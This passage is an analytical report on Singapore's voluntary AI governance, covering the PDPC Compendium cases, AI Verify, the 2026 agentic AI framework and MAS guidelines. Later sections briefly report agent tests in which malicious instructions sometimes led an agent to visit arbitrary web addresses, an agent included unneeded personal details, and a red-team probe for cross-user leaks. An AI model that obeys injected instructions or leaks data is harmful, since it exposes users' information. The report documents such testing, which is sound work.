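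Other critics worried more about who would be watched. O'Malley and Smith, in *'Smart' crime prevention?*, argue that the technology will harm Aboriginal people, whom the justice system already targets disproportionately. The Conversation's *Darwin's smart city project is about surveillance and control* makes a similar argument and reports that the lord mayor dismissed critics' concerns as those of "conspiracy theorists". The article has no figures on how Darwin's police use the cameras, so it offers reason for concern more than evidence of harm. The city's assurance that its movement data is anonymous doesn't address this concern about policing.

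The city tried ISAGO and credits it with helping to protect privacy and maintain public trust. ISAGO was published eight months after the project was completed, so it probably came too late to affect the choice of cameras. The PDPC doesn't identify anything the city changed as a result.

Right after describing the cameras as a tool against crime, the PDPC notes that commercial break-ins in Darwin fell by 38% in the year to July 2020. The figure matches the fall in the rate per 100,000 people in the Northern Territory Department of the Attorney-General and Justice's *Northern Territory Crime Statistics* (2020). The number of break-ins fell by 39%, but it also fell in places outside Darwin's camera network:

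| Commercial break-ins | Year to July 2019 | Year to July 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin | 477 | 291 | −39% |
| Palmerston | 163 | 105 | −36% |
| Katherine | 325 | 112 | −66% |
| Alice Springs | 350 | 326 | −7% |
| Whole territory | 2,436 | 1,752 | −28% |

The pandemic probably explains part of the fall. Across the territory, break-ins halved from 218 in March 2020 to 109 in April. Katherine Times' *Crime numbers fall dramatically* reported a widespread view that the lockdown was responsible, because many businesses had closed and people were confined to their homes. Police gave the same explanation for the drop in property crime over the 12 months from April 2020, according to North West Star's *NT domestic violence assault rates soar*.

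Lockdown can't be the whole explanation, because Darwin already had 30% fewer break-ins between August 2019 and February 2020 than in the same months a year earlier, compared with a fall of 16% across the territory. The cameras may have contributed. But Darwin's break-ins had fallen by a third between 2017 and 2019, mostly before the project was finished. The statistics also cover the whole city, while the cameras cover only the centre. The Northern Territory Department of the Attorney-General and Justice advises care in attributing annual changes to a particular cause. Even if the cameras did deter burglars, that would not be evidence that the AI helped, because the cameras would have been just as visible with it switched off.

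### Google, Microsoft and TAIGER

Google's case describes a tool that finds celebrities in video so that media companies can search their archives. It compares each face with a gallery of thousands of actors and athletes. An internal committee reviewed the tool against Google's 2018 AI principles, and the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility advised on human rights.

The most important safeguards limit who can use the tool and whom it can recognise. Google manually vets customers and accepts only established media or entertainment companies, or their partners, that work with professionally produced video. Google also controls the list of celebrities, and customers can't add anyone to it, even for private use. This makes it much harder to use the tool to identify members of the general public, even if nobody is monitoring for misuse. Celebrities can opt out, but the opt-out request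 is in the technical documentation, which developers are more likely to read than celebrities are. Google lets customers decide how much to involve humans.

Google tested the tool for bias and found that error rates differed by skin tone. It traced this partly to wrong skin-tone labels in the benchmark data, then adopted a dermatological skin-tone scale and labelled images by hand. The PDPC says the new scale improved the model's performance. But testers use benchmark labels only to group faces when comparing error rates, so correcting the labels makes the comparison more accurate without helping the tool recognise anyone. Wrong labels were only part of the cause, so some of the difference was presumably real. Google gives no error rates from before or after the changes.

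Microsoft's case offers general advice on chatbots rather than following one system through the framework. It uses insurance to show how the level of human involvement depends on the task. A bot that answers simple questions and passes on difficult ones may need only a human over the loop. If a bot processes claims, a person should make the decision, because a wrong rejection could harm the customer. Sompo's system, by comparison, automates payments and leaves possible rejections to people.

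Microsoft also admits that its chatbot Tay failed. Users quickly taught it to behave badly, and the company took it offline soon after launch. No other case in Volume 2 describes a system that its maker had to withdraw. Microsoft now recommends filtering offensive input, checking where training data came from and using diverse development teams. Filtering is the most relevant to Tay, but the case doesn't examine which measures would have prevented the failure. Microsoft also advises developers to tell users how reliable a bot is, but gives no reliability figures for its own.

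TAIGER's software extracts information from documents and puts it into structured fields. During a proof of concept or the early phases of production, clients check that each field is correct and report errors. Later they check the results only on a schedule. This is the same progression as at IBM, and again the PDPC doesn't report what error rate justified the change. To explain a mistake, TAIGER's engineers trace it to the first component that went wrong. They also look for predictions with similar confidence scores, which suggest that the model can't tell two answers apart.

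For AI that TAIGER uses itself, the directors of IT and security must sign off, and the chief executive and chief technology officer then approve it together. For AI it builds for clients, two technical team leads decide on deployment with the client's confirmation, and the top executives are involved only if a query needs their attention. TAIGER's clients include banks and public agencies, so errors in their systems could affect far more people than errors in TAIGER's own tools. The client may have its own approval process, but the case doesn't describe one.

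TAIGER says responsible governance has helped it win some projects over competitors. This is plausible, since a client buying unfamiliar technology may value clear procedures. But TAIGER names no client or contract, and its 2019 reorganisation also introduced staff training and closer tracking of productivity, which could have made its bids more attractive.

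## What part does the Compendium play in Singapore's voluntary approach to AI?

The Compendium is soft law, meaning official guidance that aims to shape conduct but is not legally binding. Following it does not protect an organisation from the rules that already apply. The agencies say on the last page of each volume that the contents are not meant as "an authoritative statement of the law" or a substitute for legal advice.

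The Model Framework has the same status. In the second edition, the PDPC warns that adopting it "will not absolve organisations from compliance with current laws and regulations". The PDPC also excludes legal liability for AI from the framework, so neither document sets out who must compensate people harmed by an AI system.

The most relevant binding law for most of the cases was the Personal Data Protection Act (PDPA), which governs how organisations handle personal data. UCARE.AI names the Act in its case and reports that it obtained consent before collecting and using personal data. The PDPC presents both this consent, which is a legal matter, and the company's voluntary use of competing models as responsible practice. A company using the case as a template would have to find out which parts the law requires.

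Banks also had to follow financial regulation, which is why DBS kept its fixed monitoring rules when it added the AI filter. The PDPC reminds firms in finance, healthcare and law that following the Model Framework does not mean they comply with their sector's rules. Some of the financial sector's documents were voluntary too. The PDPC's example is the principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, published as guidance in 2018.

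### How can case studies work without penalties?

Yeong (2022), in *Singapore's Approach to AI Governance*, a set of slides, described the method as "soft regs" and listed the Compendium among its practical tools. Yeong was then the PDPC's deputy commissioner. The agencies' documents suggest how the case studies are supposed to influence companies:

1. A case turns general advice into a procedure that others can copy. DBS's use of confidence scores to decide which alerts staff review is one example.
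2. The company gains a reputation. The PDPC says responsible organisations can "distinguish themselves from others" and start a "virtuous cycle of trust", in which customers' confidence lets them keep innovating.
3. The company builds up evidence for a regulator. According to the PDPC, adopting the framework helps a company demonstrate accountable data practices, for example under the PDPA. Records of who approved a model and where its data came from could be useful in an investigation.
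4. The company's experience feeds into later guidance, which gives other companies more to copy.

Reputation as an incentive protects business clients better than the people the systems score, because the clients choose the product and the people scored often do not. TAIGER's clients could ask about its procedures before signing a contract, and Visa's banks received accuracy figures. An HSBC loan applicant who didn't know about the AI score couldn't choose a bank on that basis. An MSD employee whom the model marked as likely to resign had even less choice.

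The benefit with regulators is also limited. The PDPC says good records will help a company show what it did, but it does not promise leniency.

### The arguments for and against

Speed is the easiest of the official arguments to check. IMDA launched a framework for AI agents in January 2026 and revised it four months later, after feedback from over 60 companies. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, and it became law in 2024. The comparison is a little unfair, since only the Act creates enforceable duties, but it shows how quickly guidance can respond to a new technology.

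In the slides, Yeong also argues for flexibility, calling the guidance "living documents" that will evolve with the technology. Companies supply practical knowledge that officials may lack, such as how IBM's engineers moved from checking every batch to checking only the risky ones.

Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, has argued that shared guidance spreads this knowledge more evenly. The Star's *Singapore launches framework to safeguard against rogue AI agents* (2026) reports her hope that small and medium-sized companies will benefit too. Her argument is persuasive for checklists and test methods, but less so for DBS's committees of senior leaders, which a company of twenty people could not staff.

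The Non-Profit Working Group on AI's *Response to the PDPC's "A Proposed Model AI Governance Framework"* (2019), written seven months before Volume 1 came out, argued that competition discourages voluntary adoption. Safeguards take time and money, so a company is less likely to adopt them if it thinks its rivals are rushing to market without them. The group, which included AI researchers, data scientists, academics, and members of DataKind SG and Effective Altruism SG, nevertheless welcomed the framework's first edition and agreed that companies needed baseline guidance.

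This contradicts the PDPC's claim that responsible companies stand out and benefit. Which effect is stronger depends on whether buyers can recognise good governance and will pay for it. TAIGER says its clients did. But the Compendium can't settle the question, because companies that found safeguards unprofitable had little reason to volunteer a case.

The group also wanted the PDPC to define its principles precisely enough to monitor compliance, for example by collecting sample data and decisions from companies, and to state explicitly that companies have a responsibility to avoid harming society as well as to build consumer confidence. Voluntary guidance is especially weak at preventing such harm. The PDPC can suggest that a company let people challenge a decision, but if the company refuses, those affected have to rely on existing law.

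The Compendium answered some of the group's requests better than others:

| Request in 2019 | What the Compendium offers |
|---|---|
| Monitor whether companies comply | Companies' own accounts, with no monitoring by the PDPC |
| Explain harms more fully | Brief mentions in most cases, and one withdrawn system, Microsoft's Tay |
| Consult academics and civil society | Nothing from the critics of Darwin's cameras |
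| Address AI that several companies build and run together | Examples from AI Singapore, Callsign and Visa |
| Help companies show one another that they follow the framework | Public descriptions that a rival cannot verify |

It was most useful on the division of work between companies and least useful on outside scrutiny. The PDPC had other sources of advice, including a council whose members, according to IMDA, include advocates of social and consumer interests. But the second edition offered much less on audits than the group wanted. The PDPC clarified that algorithms should be audited only at a regulator's request, and only if an audit is necessary to discover how they actually operate.

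### AI Verify and generative AI

IMDA later began to supplement companies' descriptions of their own practices with technical tests. It developed AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit, with companies including DBS, Google, Microsoft and UCARE.AI, and released it for an international pilot in May 2022. A company runs the toolkit on its own systems. It tests a model's fairness, explainability and robustness, records the company's answers to questions about its processes, and produces a report that the company can share.

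The fairness test could have filled the gap in HSBC's checks for bias. AI Verify would have helped Ngee Ann Polytechnic less, because it handles common prediction models that use tables or images, and the polytechnic's model used text.

IMDA also acknowledges that AI Verify does not set ethical standards or guarantee that a system is safe or free from bias. A test might show that a bank declines one group more often than another, but the bank still has to decide whether the difference is acceptable. The bank also runs the test itself and chooses who sees the report, so a poor result may never become public.

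The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that IMDA set up to develop the new tools, still recommends the Compendium alongside them. Its guide, *Where is your organisation on your responsible AI journey* (2024), directs organisations without internal AI governance to the Model Framework and the Compendium. Those that already have it can assess their practices with ISAGO and AI Verify's process checklist, or test their models with the toolkit.

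AI Verify's original tests do not cover generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content. IMDA and the foundation wrote separate guidance for it, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024). It stresses the quality of training data and the use of trusted sources, and treats personal data and copyright material as potentially contentious. Copyright was a minor issue in the 2020 cases, where companies mostly used their own or their clients' records.

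### New case studies for AI agents

IMDA again used case studies in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which covers AI agents. These can plan and act over several steps, for example by updating a database or making a payment. The ministry invited organisations to submit case studies when it announced the first version in January, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Version 1.5, of 20 May 2026, includes 14 case studies, with MSD and Google again among the contributors, and IMDA's own example of how to deploy OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant.

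The format is closer to the short company illustrations of 2020 than to a Compendium case. IMDA asks for cases that ideally demonstrate one area of the new framework and prints them next to the relevant advice. Readers can find a useful practice more easily, but they learn less about how the rest of the system is governed.

The bank OCBC's case, like DBS's, concerns checks against financial crime. OCBC's private banking subsidiary, Bank of Singapore, examines where its clients' wealth came from. Its AI agents extract information from tax submissions, company reports, property documents and dividend statements, then draft a memo. Staff check the work at critical points and approve the final version.

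| | DBS (2020) | OCBC (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Score money-laundering alerts | Draft memos on clients' wealth |
| What the AI can do alone | Dismiss alerts that are very probably false | Extract, draft and check, but not decide |
| Who approved deployment | Head of the legal and compliance group | Not stated |
| Development data | Numbers of alerts and customers | Not stated |
| Error rate | Not stated | Not stated |

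OCBC gives its AI less authority than DBS did, although OCBC's technology is newer. OCBC's case study is also clearer about the agents' limits. They cannot start work on their own or decide whether to accept a client. But it contains less evidence, because OCBC says it wanted more consistent analysis and less manual work but gives no figures for either.

Human approval may also be a weaker safeguard than it appears. IMDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially after it has performed well. It suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to review them, since few changes or very quick reviews may mean people are approving everything. The HSBC and Omada cases left out this information. OCBC doesn't report it either, nor does X0PA, whose agents help recruiters shortlist candidates.

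The 2020 harm matrix did not settle what to do when the potential harm is severe. Dayos, a Singapore company that automates office work, offers an answer. It scored each type of internal IT request by the severity of a mistake, whether the action could be undone and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent handles 60% of requests alone, and a reviewer regularly audits a sample. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

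The approach is sensible, but it depends on classifying each request correctly. Dayos treats password resets and access requests as fully reversible. But someone with a wrongly granted login could copy confidential data before the next audit, and cancelling the login wouldn't undo that.

Some of the new cases report failures, which were rare in the Compendium. Google and three Singapore government agencies tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. When an agent helped people apply for social assistance, it included unnecessary personal details in "a significant number of cases". In another test, malicious instructions sometimes made an agent visit arbitrary web addresses. IMDA does not give the rates, but readers can still learn what to test for.

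Outside firms also do some testing. In IMDA's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, the consultancy Knovel Engineering tested whether an AI agent at the property company City Developments Limited leaked information between users. Knovel used seven accounts with different access rights to ask indirect questions about four areas of the business. This is stronger evidence than a company's description of its own controls, because the tester tries to get around them.

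The new collection also shows the reputational incentive. Two days after version 1.5 came out, Dayos (2026) issued a press release that used its case to advertise its product and list prices. The release presented the framework as the first government standard for what counts as "truly agentic", although IMDA's text says there is no consensus on what defines an agent. Dayos added that qualifying customers could recover 30 to 50% of their costs under another IMDA programme. Singapore's voluntary approach can combine publicity with public money, which may motivate companies more than publicity alone. This combination also gives them a reason to present their cases as favourably as possible.

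### What rules apply in late 2026?

Singapore still relies on voluntary frameworks and sector-specific rules, according to the summary above Chee's *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* (2026). The law firm Joyce A. Tan & Partners, in Mondaq's *Comparative Guide*, also finds "no omnibus laws governing AI in Singapore", but notes that some industries have regulations on its use. The PDPA still applies when AI uses personal data.

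The 2020 documents remain in official use. In May 2026 IMDA offered both volumes of the Compendium on its website and invited new use cases. The page was partly out of date, since it still carried a request for comments on the draft generative AI framework by March 2024. The agent framework also builds on the 2020 text.

Ministers have begun to discuss stronger measures. In September 2026 Teo raised the idea of AI safety regulation, according to AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026). CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reports that by October the government was considering more protection where the risks are high. In November Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, told Parliament that Singapore was working with industry, regulators and international partners on safeguards and standards for AI agents, according to AsiaOne's *Who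 answers for AI agents?* (2026).

Finance has moved furthest. On 7 October 2026, MAS issued guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions, which take effect a year later. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that firms should assign clear responsibility for AI and manage its risks from development through use, in proportion to the risk. The guidelines are supervisory expectations rather than a new law, but MAS supervises the firms, so a bank has more reason to follow them than a software company has to follow the Compendium.

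The guidelines also clarify who is accountable for third-party AI, which the Callsign and Visa cases left to the companies involved. Financial institutions remain accountable for AI in their services even if a third party developed or runs it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). For example, a bank that uses an outside identity checker can't pass all responsibility to the supplier.

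MAS plans to ask the financial sector in 2027 what further guidance on AI agents would help (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*). Meanwhile, it is still using the Compendium's method. Its Future of Finance Institute, which began work in November 2026, brings financial institutions together to share practical ideas on AI and develop good practices for agents (Tan, 2026, *MAS' Future of Finance Institute starts operations with AI focus*).
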